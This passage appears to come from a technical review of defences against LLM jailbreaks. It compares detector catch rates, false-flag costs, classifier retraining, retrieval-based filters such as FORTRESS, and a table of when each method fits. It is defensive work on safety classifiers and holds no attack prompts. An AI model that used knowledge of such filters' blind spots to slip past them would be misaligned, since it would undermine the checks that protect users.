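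In tests on ten kinds of jailbreak, the detector found about 95% of the unfamiliar prompts. The updated classifier reached its best catch rate on held-out jailbreaks after a median of two updates, and after 38 in the slowest case, with each update taking 0.6 seconds. By comparison, with η = 0.1, the combiner in the first worked example needed 11 labelled errors to change its decision.

These results come from easy conditions, since each stream contained only one kind of jailbreak and every prompt in it was harmful. In live traffic, the system would also have to handle unusual but benign requests. The reported precision implies that the detector flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary test prompts. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, that rate would produce about 345 false flags per 10,000 requests, compared with ten real attacks. The provider would therefore need labels for the flagged requests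 before training on them, and reviewing them would take about six hours.

After the updates, the classifier scored an F1 of 85% on the ordinary prompts, compared with 80% for the best Llama Guard under the same procedure. Two thirds of those prompts were harmful, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would also score about 80%. The F1 score alone doesn't show how many benign requests the updated classifier would block.

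Yang and colleagues also updated a single copy of the classifier on all ten kinds of attack in turn, and it caught every held-out attack. But they tested each kind just after training on it, so this doesn't show whether the classifier could still catch the earlier kinds. Sangfor's figures hardly fell over five later updates, which is better evidence that retraining need not cause forgetting.

Two newer methods aim to make better use of a limited number of labels. *DriftGuard* (2026) monitors several signals of drift in toxic comments and retrains on examples chosen to match the failures it finds, instead of on a random sample. *LiSA* (2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and builds a memory of rules from occasional, sometimes mistaken user reports. It applies broad rules only when enough reports support them.

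### Adding examples instead of training

FORTRESS (Chang and Tsai, 2025) compares each new request with a database of known prompts. It also measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a language model, to catch attacks that resemble nothing in the database. An ensemble rule combines the two signals with a language model. FORTRESS scored an F1 of 91.6% across nine benchmarks and ran more than five times as fast as leading fine-tuned classifiers.

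To cover a new attack, the provider adds examples to the database. *Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) uses the same method, and *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) builds a filter from a model's activations without training. A single new example can affect every similar request at once, which is much faster than reweighting. For the same reason, a single false label may do more harm than in a combiner that adjusts its weights gradually.

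### Which method suits which situation

A provider can use several of these methods together. A router, an OR rule, a retrained classifier and a fixed mixture each produce a verdict, so each can join the pool as an expert. Adding a router to the four classifiers in the running case raises the regret bound only from 83 errors to 90, and the combiner will reduce the router's weight if it starts to fail.

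The table shows when each method is the better main response to a new attack.

| Method | Label supply | Speed of drift | Computing cost | Must an existing classifier catch the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | A steady stream that includes enough attacks, about ten extra errors per shift at η = 0.1 | The best classifier stays the same for hundreds of labels or more | Low for updates, but every classifier must run on the labelled requests | Yes, and it must do better across the traffic as a whole |
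| Retraining | Examples of the new attack, which a model can help write | The attack lasts longer than retraining takes, from under a day to several weeks | High for each update, with nothing extra per request | No |
| Fixed OR rule | Few after setup, mainly benign requests to check false alarms | Attacks change faster than labels arrive | High, since nearly every request goes through every classifier | Yes, but any one is enough |
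| Learned router | A large labelled set at the start, then examples of each new kind of attack | The mix of known attacks changes quickly, but new kinds are rare | Low to moderate: the router plus a few classifiers per request | Yes, and the router must send the attack to it |
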